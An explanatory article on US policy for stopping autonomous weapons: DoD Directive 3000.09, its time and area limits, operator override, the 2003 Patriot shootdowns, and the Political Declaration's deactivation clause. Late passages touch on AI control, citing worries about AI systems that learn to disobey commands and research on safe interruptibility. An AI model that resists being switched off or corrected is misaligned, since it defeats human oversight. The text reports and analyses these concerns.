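# United States policy on terminating engagements by autonomous weapons: DoD Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration

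## The 2012 directive: human judgment and three ways to stop a weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States military's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version on 21 November 2012, and the department issued a revised version in January 2023. A month later the United States launched the Political Declaration, a non-binding statement on military AI that other states have since endorsed, and in June 2026 the president ordered another update of the directive. Part of this policy covers how to stop such a weapon after a person has switched it on, if the attack goes wrong or no longer makes sense.

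A directive is an instruction from the department's leadership to the department itself, not a statute or a treaty. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) binds the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies when they design, buy, test or use weapons with autonomous functions. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the 2023 version in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) and describes its core as guidance to the department's own components on what they have to do. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations abroad. It also does not cover police and border agencies, or certain weapons, including mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

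The working group that drafted the directive first studied how the military had already used autonomy, what lessons it had learned and where the technology might go, according to *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper that the United States submitted to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The directive's stated aim is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It defines both terms broadly. A failure is any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. The listed causes include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a weapon that an enemy has fooled has failed even if every part of it works. An unintended engagement is a use of force that damages people or objects the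 operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The obvious example is the accidental killing of civilians or friendly troops. In 2018 the United States added a less obvious one, an attack on a properly authorized target after a cease-fire has changed the circumstances.

### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system is one that can "select and engage targets" on its own after a person has activated it. (The glossary doesn't define an engagement, which is an attack on a target.) The usual example is the Israeli Harpy drone. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the Harpy circles over a region for up to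 nine hours, waits for a radar signal that matches its onboard library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks it. The Harpy is decades old, and its task does not require machine learning.

Human-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which the 2023 directive renamed "operator-supervised", are autonomous weapons designed to let a person step in and end an engagement. Like other autonomous weapons, they select and engage targets unaided. One example is the Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, and switches it to an automatic mode when more threats are coming in than a human can track (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). In an interview with the researcher Frank Sauer, *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), Scharre estimated that at least thirty countries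 have some kind of supervised defensive system.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. With the Javelin missile, for example, a soldier identifies the target and the missile guides itself to it. Scharre told Sauer that many such munitions cannot be recalled after release, and compared them to an attack dog with blinders on. A semi-autonomous weapon is therefore not necessarily easier to stop than an autonomous one.

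Public discussion often uses different terms for the same categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a "human in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons to a "human on the loop" and other autonomous weapons to a "human out of the loop".

### Self-termination, override and deactivation

Three provisions of the 2012 directive concern stopping a weapon. They apply to different weapons and make different parties responsible.

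One of them concerns what the weapon does by itself. Testing, training and doctrine must ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems alike "complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A system that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or seek further human input before continuing. Call this self-termination. The directive gives no number of minutes. The limit is whatever the commander and operator intended, so somebody has to turn an intention into a setting, or into a choice of weapon, before launch. The cease-fire case shows why the drafters cared about time: the longer a weapon searches, the likelier it is that the facts behind the order have changed. (The 2023 directive added a limit on area.)

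A weapon also needs a working communications link to ask for human input, so one that has lost its link can only stop. The mechanism for stopping can be very simple and work without anyone watching. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), another paper for the Geneva talks, lists two examples as possible precautions: rounds that self-destruct in flight and torpedoes that sink to the bottom after a miss.

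Operator override, a person's power to break off an attack, comes from the directive's glossary. The glossary defines a human-supervised system as one that gives operators the ability to "intervene and terminate engagements", including after a weapon failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The policy section does not require every autonomous weapon to be human-supervised. The directive does give program managers a reason to want an override, because a supervised system can skip senior review, the extra approval by three top officials, if it defends a crewed base or vehicle against sudden attack and does not select people as targets. But an autonomous weapon with no override can still go ahead if those officials approve it. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to search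 for its target where communications are down. Nobody could overrule the missile after launch, and he regards that as compatible with the policy.

The remaining provision requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous system to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives traceable feedback on the system's status, and that provides "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". This applies to all covered weapons, but the directive sets no time limit for deactivation and does not require that the procedure reach a weapon already in the middle of an attack. A crew can prevent a gun's next burst by switching it out of automatic mode, but it cannot deactivate a missile that has no data link once the missile has been fired.

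### What "appropriate" means

These provisions fall under the directive's general standard that every covered weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary does not define this phrase, although it defines terms as minor as "regression testing."

The omission was deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats explained that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. The 2018 working paper added that "appropriate" can also differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions within a single weapon, and that less human involvement is sometimes better. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, for example, hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner working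 by hand. The United States also acknowledged in the paper that the wording reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons whose programming makes targeting "decisions". Scharre, speaking of the Geneva talks and not of his own drafting, gave another reason to build a standard around people. Reasonable experts disagree about what machines will be able to do in ten or twenty years, but the question of which decisions humans ought to make should, in principle, stay the same.

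The United States distinguishes human judgment from human control. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strike the machine recommends. That operator has control but exercises almost no judgment. Taking control away from a person can also serve what that person wants. An Air Force system does this when it takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot a few seconds later, once the danger has passed.

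For Horowitz, human judgment is an informed human decision before the use of force. With Phalanx, the commander makes one such decision by authorizing the system to protect the ship, and the operator makes another by switching it to automatic. With a more autonomous successor to the Air Force's planned drone wingmen, a commander could authorize a mission against enemy bombers, and the aircraft would then find the bombers and fire. Horowitz concedes that an autonomous tank would be much harder to justify, given the variety of things it might meet on the ground. The United States took a similar position in a 2020 paper, stating that an operator may lawfully activate a weapon without intending to strike any specific target, provided that precautions and reliability are sufficient. The paper lists monitoring the weapon while it runs among the precautions that commanders "may" take.

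If one sound decision at launch can satisfy the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment," the standard does not by itself give anyone the means to call off an attack.

### The rule that isn't there

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, though many people, including some in the military, believe it does. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that department policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize the engagement. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim two months later. In the 2022 CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen wrote of Pelini, "He is simply wrong." Allen points out that the directive expressly exempts from senior review the same counter-drone uses that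 Pelini thought it forbade.

Opponents of these weapons had made the same correction. ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, from a group that campaigns for robot arms control, complained that people had widely mistaken the policy for caution, and that some took it for a ten-year moratorium. Horowitz recalls that outside groups seemed to imagine the Pentagon stockpiling killer robots in the basement, while many insiders thought the weapons were prohibited. His office deliberately left "human in the loop" out of the 2023 text, but the misunderstanding persisted. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, a Defense Department official cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is defensible if the loop means the chain of command that authorizes an operation, but it is false as a description of who approves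 each engagement.

### Judgment against control

Many campaigners and states at Geneva prefer another standard, "meaningful human control". In a briefing for the April 2018 session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) urged governments to define the weapons at issue as those that operate without such control over identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. According to the campaign's report on that session (2018), Austria and others proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and a group of African states recommended one "at the earliest".

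Human Rights Watch (2023) grants that the American wording recognizes the value of human judgment, which it considers essential for complying with the law of war, but counts the phrase among the ambiguities that the department failed to clear up in 2023. The best argument for requiring human control builds on that ambiguity. A standard with no minimum lets the department that wants a weapon decide how little judgment is enough, and it may settle for a single decision made well before the attack. Civilians can move into the area in the meantime. If the law required control over the application of force, someone would have to be able to notice them and stop the attack.

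The United States replies that human control is the wrong measure. The 2018 paper argued that governments interpret the term differently, and that existing treaties aim to distinguish soldiers from civilians and limit harm, with control as one means to those ends. Horowitz adds that "meaningful human control" implies a degree of supervision that many precision-guided missiles already in service do not meet, let alone unguided weapons such as artillery shells, which a crew cannot call back. CNA (2018), a research organization, reached a related conclusion and urged the Geneva talks to focus more on reducing inadvertent attacks than on the process of human control.

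The gap between American policy and the campaigners' position is narrower than the slogans suggest. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, names three accepted forms of control: limits on the weapon's parameters, limits on the environment of use, and human interaction during use. A time limit after which the weapon ends its own attack already counts as a limit on parameters. The remaining dispute is whether a person must also be able to interact with the weapon while it is operating, which American policy leaves to case-by-case judgment. Campaigners have less reason to call their version a safeguard because, according to Just Security, "meaningful" is as ambiguous as "appropriate".

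### Whether a supervisor can stop it in time

The Army's experience with Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, casts doubt on both camps' tendency to assume that a person who has the power to stop a weapon will manage to use it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. *The U.S. military kindly asks you to trust its death robots* (Stilwell, 2018) reports that both men in the Tornado and the American pilot were killed.

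John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives an insider's account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on the system's automatic mode. In the first incident, the system classified the Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars, and the crew's rules allowed them to engage it in self-defense. Commanders then wanted a second look before firing, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready.

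The second shootdown happened under that arrangement. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked onto the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

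People could override the system and in theory had time to do so, but they lacked a reason to doubt it. Brookings cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. A general told Hawley's laboratory that the crews' job was 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

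Two shootdowns by one weapon are a small sample, and Phalanx, which operates over open water, has a better record, according to Horowitz. The United States drew a milder lesson in its 2018 paper, which cites the Patriot accidents as evidence that better training and adherence to procedure can prevent unintended engagements. Hawley agrees that training was too short, but is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system. The Army changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system's identifications, but similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

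In 2003 the military stopped relying on the override. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get that authorization, and Hawley judges that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

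## The 2023 revision: limits of time and area, and who approves

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the revised directive on 25 January 2023. The department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and Horowitz told reporters that day that the new text was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. That description fits the document as a whole, but the drafters reworked the sentence about when a weapon must stop itself.

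The 2012 clause limited only the duration of engagements, which had to be consistent with what the commander and operator intended. Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the 2023 directive adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". As before, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must terminate it or seek operator input.

The area limit closes a gap in the 2012 wording, which would have allowed a weapon with ten minutes of its permitted time left to follow a moving target into the next valley. Scharre (2023) concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The limits can still be very wide, because the directive sets no maximum and leaves them to the commander's intentions. It also gives no examples of the "other" constraints, though a minimum visibility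 for a weapon that finds its targets by camera would presumably count.

The 2023 revision also requires a weapon that has run out of time to "obtain" operator input before continuing, where the 2012 directive required it to "seek" that input. Read literally, the old clause let a weapon continue once it had requested input, even if no operator responded.

Another change weakens the clause. In 2012, testing, training and doctrine had to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, and now they have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch agrees. One argument for the change is that no test program can ensure how a weapon will behave, since testers cannot try every battlefield. But somebody now has to decide how often a weapon may fail to stop on time. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering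 oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none.

### Forty minutes over a ten-kilometer box

To illustrate the clause, suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone like the Harpy, to attack enemy radars, and the operator limits it to a 10 km by 10 km area and 40 minutes. Nobody has selected a particular radar, so this is an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but the 2023 glossary excludes a general class or type of target from that term. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision.

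Suppose the munition detects a radar inside the box after 25 minutes. It attacks, and nobody has to approve the shot, because the clause requires only that the engagement fall within the time and area the commander intended.

If the munition finds nothing within 40 minutes, it must stop unless the operator gives it more time over the link. The directive does not specify how it must stop. The munition might fly home or crash in an empty field. It would also have to stop, or get permission to continue, if it was chasing a truck-mounted radar at minute 30 and the truck drove out of the box.

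If the enemy jams the link at minute 15, the munition may keep searching and may still attack, because jamming alone does not trigger the clause. When the 40 minutes run out, it cannot obtain operator input, so it must terminate the engagement. The munition therefore has to store its limits on board and track the time and its own position, which is harder if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation.

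In the last case, the link is down and the commander wants to recall the munition at minute 20 because a cease-fire has begun or refugees have entered the area. The munition is inside its permitted area and has 20 minutes left. Because it can still complete an engagement within the limits set at launch, the clause does not require it to stop, and it may destroy a radar at minute 35 despite the commander's wishes.

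Such an attack may no longer be consistent with the commander's intentions, but the clause governs what designers and testers build in beforehand, and a weapon without a communications link cannot receive word that those intentions have changed. The human judgment standard does not necessarily prevent the attack either, since the Congressional Research Service (2026) reads it as a standard that a person's decision to deploy the weapon can satisfy. The US government said in 2018 that a strike after a cease-fire can be an unintended engagement, so the directive aims to make such strikes less likely, but it does not guarantee a recall.

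The commander can guard against this by choosing tighter limits before launch. A 15-minute timer would have ended the search before the commander changed their mind, but the weapon would also have missed the radar that turned up at minute 25.

### When an engagement begins

The example works only if searching is part of the engagement, and the directive does not define "engagement." If an engagement begins only when the munition dives at a radar, then there is no engagement to terminate when a munition has found nothing after 40 minutes, and the clause limits only the last few seconds of its flight.

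The glossary gives this narrow reading some support. It describes autonomous weapons as able to "select and engage" targets, and target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which suggests that engagement comes after selection. But a geographic area would be an odd limit to put on a dive that lasts seconds, and Scharre's conclusion about unbounded weapons only follows if the search counts as part of the engagement. The broad reading makes better sense of the clause, though a program office could find wording to support the narrow one.

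The 2023 glossary adds a sentence to the definition of failure that makes the department's expected level of caution more explicit. Minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not getting the risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets". A designer therefore does not have to set a timer so short that the munition never attacks. Human Rights Watch replies that a weapon should never engage targets if it targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

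### Two safeguards that the drafters removed

The 2012 directive had a specific rule for lost communications with semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile-carrying drone with a remote pilot. It required designers to ensure that, if the link degraded or failed, the system would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no such rule.

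The loss of the 2012 rule on lost links matters less than it seems, because the 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone built to choose its own targets whenever it loses its pilot would have such a mode and would need approval. Senior officials could have approved such a drone under the 2012 directive as well. But the old rule also covered unintended behavior, because it required a design that would not pick new targets after losing its link. The new test depends on which modes the weapon is meant to have.

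The 2023 directive also removes a restriction on waivers. Both versions let the deputy secretary of defense waive the requirements of senior review in an emergency, but the 2012 directive excepted the legal review, which checks that a weapon complies with the law of war and other applicable law. Paragraph 2.9.c of the 2023 directive still requires the heads of the military departments and other components to ensure that lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The waiver does not extend to that paragraph, so the deputy secretary can now set aside the requirement that senior reviewers confirm the legal review has happened, but not the legal review itself.

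### Senior review

The invented munition would need approval twice, from three officials each time.

| Stage | Who approves | What they verify about stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design keeps engagements within the intended time, area and other limits, and otherwise terminates them or obtains operator input |
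| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Trained operators have clear procedures to deactivate functions; tests have shown that technicians can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior |

The termination clause appears on the checklist for the design but not on the one for the finished weapon. Before fielding, officials verify that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions. The general testing requirement still covers termination, but the fielding checklist does not specifically require officials to verify that the munition stopped when it should have during testing.

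Formal development starts fairly late, after the preliminary design review or its equivalent in a major program. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not regulate earlier research, prototyping and experiments. But putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, so approval to hunt radars in a desert would probably not cover hunting vehicles in a city.

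A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises program offices on whether they need a review and prepares the material for the three officials. Scharre's account of the old process suggests that the group was created because the 2012 directive required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to ask.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

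- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment, not people;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again targeting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some kinds of electronic attack do.

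It can be hard to tell whether an attack falls within the semi-autonomous exemption. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, detected by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether drones that then find and attack the tanks one by one are still attacking a group that a person selected. A weapon's intended use also matters. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but its operators make the final decision to engage, so in practice it works as a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive bars combatant commanders from using such a weapon outside an exemption without specific approval.

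The 2023 revision widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. Scharre reads the 2012 version as requiring people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version allows networked defense from a distance and adds an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire with no one able to stop it. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but a glitch could also set the weapon off and kill people.

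This reading can be challenged, because an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that operators can override only over a network arguably does not qualify for the exemption, though the directive does not resolve the point.

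Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work" in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. A robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself and then use it against any tanks it met. The exemption allows only equipment as targets, but tanks usually have people inside.

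An exemption removes only the senior review. The termination clause is in paragraph 1.2.a, which applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers, including both a ship's defensive gun and the invented munition. The deputy secretary can also waive the review requirements in paragraph 1.2.c and Section 4 in cases of "urgent military need", but cannot waive paragraph 1.2.a. In either case, the weapon must still stop at its limits of time and area, but three senior officials no longer have to verify beforehand that it was designed to do so.

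Scharre calls the waiver an escape clause from the whole approval process and notes that it has become easier to request. The 2012 directive named three officials joined by "and", while the 2023 directive names four joined by "or", so in theory any one of them can request a waiver without the others' agreement.

### Which weapons have gone through review

In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in March 2019 that none had been required to. The outlet later pointed out that either no program had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any program that did had received a waiver. Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

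These statements are compatible with decades of American autonomous weapons, because systems such as Phalanx fall under the defensive exemption.

After the revision, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had been through the review. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, one declined to comment on individual weapons. In March, *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) reported no evidence that the 2019 finding had changed. In August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy indicated that the department had started the review process but that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the managers of Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems, were consulting the department's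 policy staff on how the directive applied to them. These accounts do not show whether any weapon passed, failed or received a waiver.

The latest known figure from an official is therefore zero, given in 2022. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the military had deployed offensive fully autonomous weapons, and no direct denial from the Pentagon. Congress now requires an annual report on approvals, and the first was due by the end of 2025.

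### The critics and the drafters

In a joint critique in February 2023, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard welcomed the area limit but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons. They asked the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. Secrecy matters more under the 2023 wording because outsiders cannot judge whether confidence in a weapon is "sufficient" without knowing what the reviewers saw. The directive also requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's AI principles and strategy, but there is some reason to doubt compliance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its AI guidelines. The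 finding does not show that any program evaded senior review.

Two of the critics' textual objections are weaker. One of them is to the deletion of references to "loss of control", which the critics regret because they see control as including the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the judgment behind it. A Pentagon official answered that the change was for technical accuracy, because "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The deleted phrase referred to loss of control "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers, and the 2023 text still covers that danger as interference with the system.

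The critics also worry that the new definition of an unintended engagement leaves out indirect harm, such as harm to civilians who depend on infrastructure that a strike destroys. The old definition referred to force "resulting in damage" to unintended people or objects, while the new one refers to force used "against" them. The official said the aim was to broaden the term to cover anything the weapon was not supposed to target. Under that reading, a shot at the wrong aircraft counts even if it misses. Both versions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage, which partly addresses the critics' concern.

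The larger disagreement is over whether a clear approval process restrains these weapons or encourages their development. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" and facilitates development. Horowitz does not dispute that it permits these weapons, but argues that the review is a simple checklist of what any weapon should be able to show, such as lawful use and reliable performance, and that imaginary prohibitions had been holding the military back. Scharre points out that acquisition officials must now document why a weapon is exempt from review, before development and again before fielding, which makes it harder for a weapon that needs review to avoid it.

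Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, regardless of what a review concluded. Horowitz prefers to offer the directive and the Political Declaration as a model for other countries writing their own policies.

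## The Political Declaration: disengaging or deactivating systems that misbehave

The United States launched the Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, three weeks after Hicks approved the revised directive, and issued a new version that November. Under it, states should guard against failures in their military AI, and both versions mention disengaging or deactivating a system that shows "unintended behavior". This wording comes from AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, but it is weaker in the final Declaration.

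### From "Governable" to the Declaration

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense, proposed the principles in October 2019. Its fifth principle, "Governable", called for AI systems that could detect and avoid unintended harm, and for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that misbehaved. The board did not ask for a complete off switch. A footnote in its *AI Principles* explains that the military might already use weapons without AI that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, so a stricter requirement for AI could constrain it. The footnote also calls it "not unreasonable" to worry about AI systems that learn to disobey commands.

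Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted an edited version of the principles in February 2020 for both combat and non-combat uses. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the department will design and engineer AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the edits to lawyers.

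One of the edits removed the words "human or automated", which were the only indication of who or what stops the system. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* took the principle to mean that human operators must be able to disengage or deactivate systems, but read literally, the text gives that ability to the AI capabilities themselves. In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, Shanahan explained that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems. Either a person with a switch or an automatic cut-off would meet that requirement.

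Paragraph 1.2.f(5) of the 2023 directive repeats the principle, which makes it a requirement for weapons, but only for the AI in them. Before formal development, senior reviewers verify that plans exist to follow the AI principles. Before fielding, they verify that the weapon's use of AI will be consistent with those principles. The Department of Defense also assigned two offices to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", since testers can do little to test for "unintended behavior" until someone lists the behaviors that count.

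The February 2023 Declaration kept the design requirement almost intact. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the text, which says states "should design and engineer" military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate misbehaving systems, and should add other safeguards against serious failures. The November version, available in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), says only that states should have "appropriate safeguards". It gives the ability to respond to unintended behavior as an example of a safeguard, and disengaging or deactivating the system as an example of a response. A state can therefore follow the November text and still field a system it cannot deactivate, if it considers its other safeguards appropriate.

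| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a system | A design feature of all military AI, alongside other safeguards against serious failures | An example of an appropriate safeguard against failures |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on their use | No provision |
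| Training | Users can make context-informed judgments | The same, plus less risk that users trust the machine too readily |
| Exports | States should discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No provision |

The February text had twelve practices and the November text has ten measures. The November text dropped the practice on nuclear weapons. It also moved the one on continued discussions to a separate list of commitments and removed its reference to exports.

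The removal of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is surprising because the phrase is the directive's central standard. The November text still mentions judgment in its measure on training, under which users should be competent to exercise it. But it no longer includes a provision that personnel should exercise any particular level of judgment when they develop, deploy or use military AI.

The sentence on nuclear weapons was the February text's one significant innovation, according to *The American Journal of International Law*'s note *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). It was also the only practice that required "human control", a term that American diplomats resist for other weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge together in 2022. Deleting the sentence does not cancel that pledge, but the other endorsing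 states never made it.

Some changes made the text stricter. The safeguards now cover all failures, not only serious ones, and states should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians.

The United States may have softened the wording to win other states' support. As of the journal's October 2023 issue, eight months after the launch, it had not announced any endorsing states. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show which changes mattered to which governments.

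### A different trigger

The directive's termination clause applies only to weapons and depends on limits of time and area. Paragraph J of the Declaration, its measure on safeguards, applies whenever and wherever a system behaves in unintended ways. It covers "any and all military AI capabilities", including those used for payroll, promotions and intelligence analysis, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy and Chris Jenks is an Army law-of-war adviser; only Steene helped develop the Declaration.

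Suppose the loitering munition with 40 minutes to search a 10 km by 10 km box mistakes a civilian weather radar for an enemy one after 12 minutes. The termination clause does not apply, because the munition is still within its limits. The "Governable" principle and the Declaration do cover this case, because nobody intended the munition to attack weather radars. If the munition instead runs out of time, the clause applies even though the munition has not misbehaved. An attack after a cease-fire could also be called unintended behavior, but the Declaration does no more than the clause to stop a munition that has lost its communications link.

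### Who notices the behavior

Detecting unintended behavior requires a person or a system to compare what the weapon is doing with what people intended it to do, and the Declaration does not specify who or what should make that comparison. A limit of time or area is easier to detect, because the weapon needs only a clock and a position fix.

An operator with the power to stop a system may have no reason to doubt it, as happened with the Patriot crews in 2003. Steene and Jenks give the example of automated stopping on space-launch vehicles, where AI-enabled monitoring can trigger a rocket's self-destruct system much faster than a person could. This example supports letting a machine stop a system, but it is an easy case because a rocket's departure from its planned path can be measured. A munition that has misidentified a radar may fly normally, and if the same software identifies targets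 and checks for mistakes, it will probably approve the attack. A separate monitor with its own data, such as a map of known civilian radars, could catch some of these errors.

The Defense Innovation Board recommended that AI systems in high-risk, less mature uses be able to detect when they have left the conditions they were designed for, and then ask a human for guidance or, in some cases, halt. For a weapon without a communications link, designers have to build in both the detection and the halt before launch. The board also pointed to research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on "safe interruptibility", which found that some learning systems can still learn to behave optimally when operators interrupt them. This helps prevent a system from learning the wrong lesson from being switched off, but it doesn't help an operator whose command is blocked by radio jamming.

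Halting can be dangerous too. If a ship's defensive gun shuts itself down during a missile attack because of an odd sensor reading, the crew may die. Steene and Jenks say that safeguards should be stricter where failure would be more serious, which is sensible for a text that covers both payroll software and missiles. But that reasoning doesn't fully explain the November wording, because the 2020 principle and the February text also covered all military AI and required the ability to disengage or deactivate.

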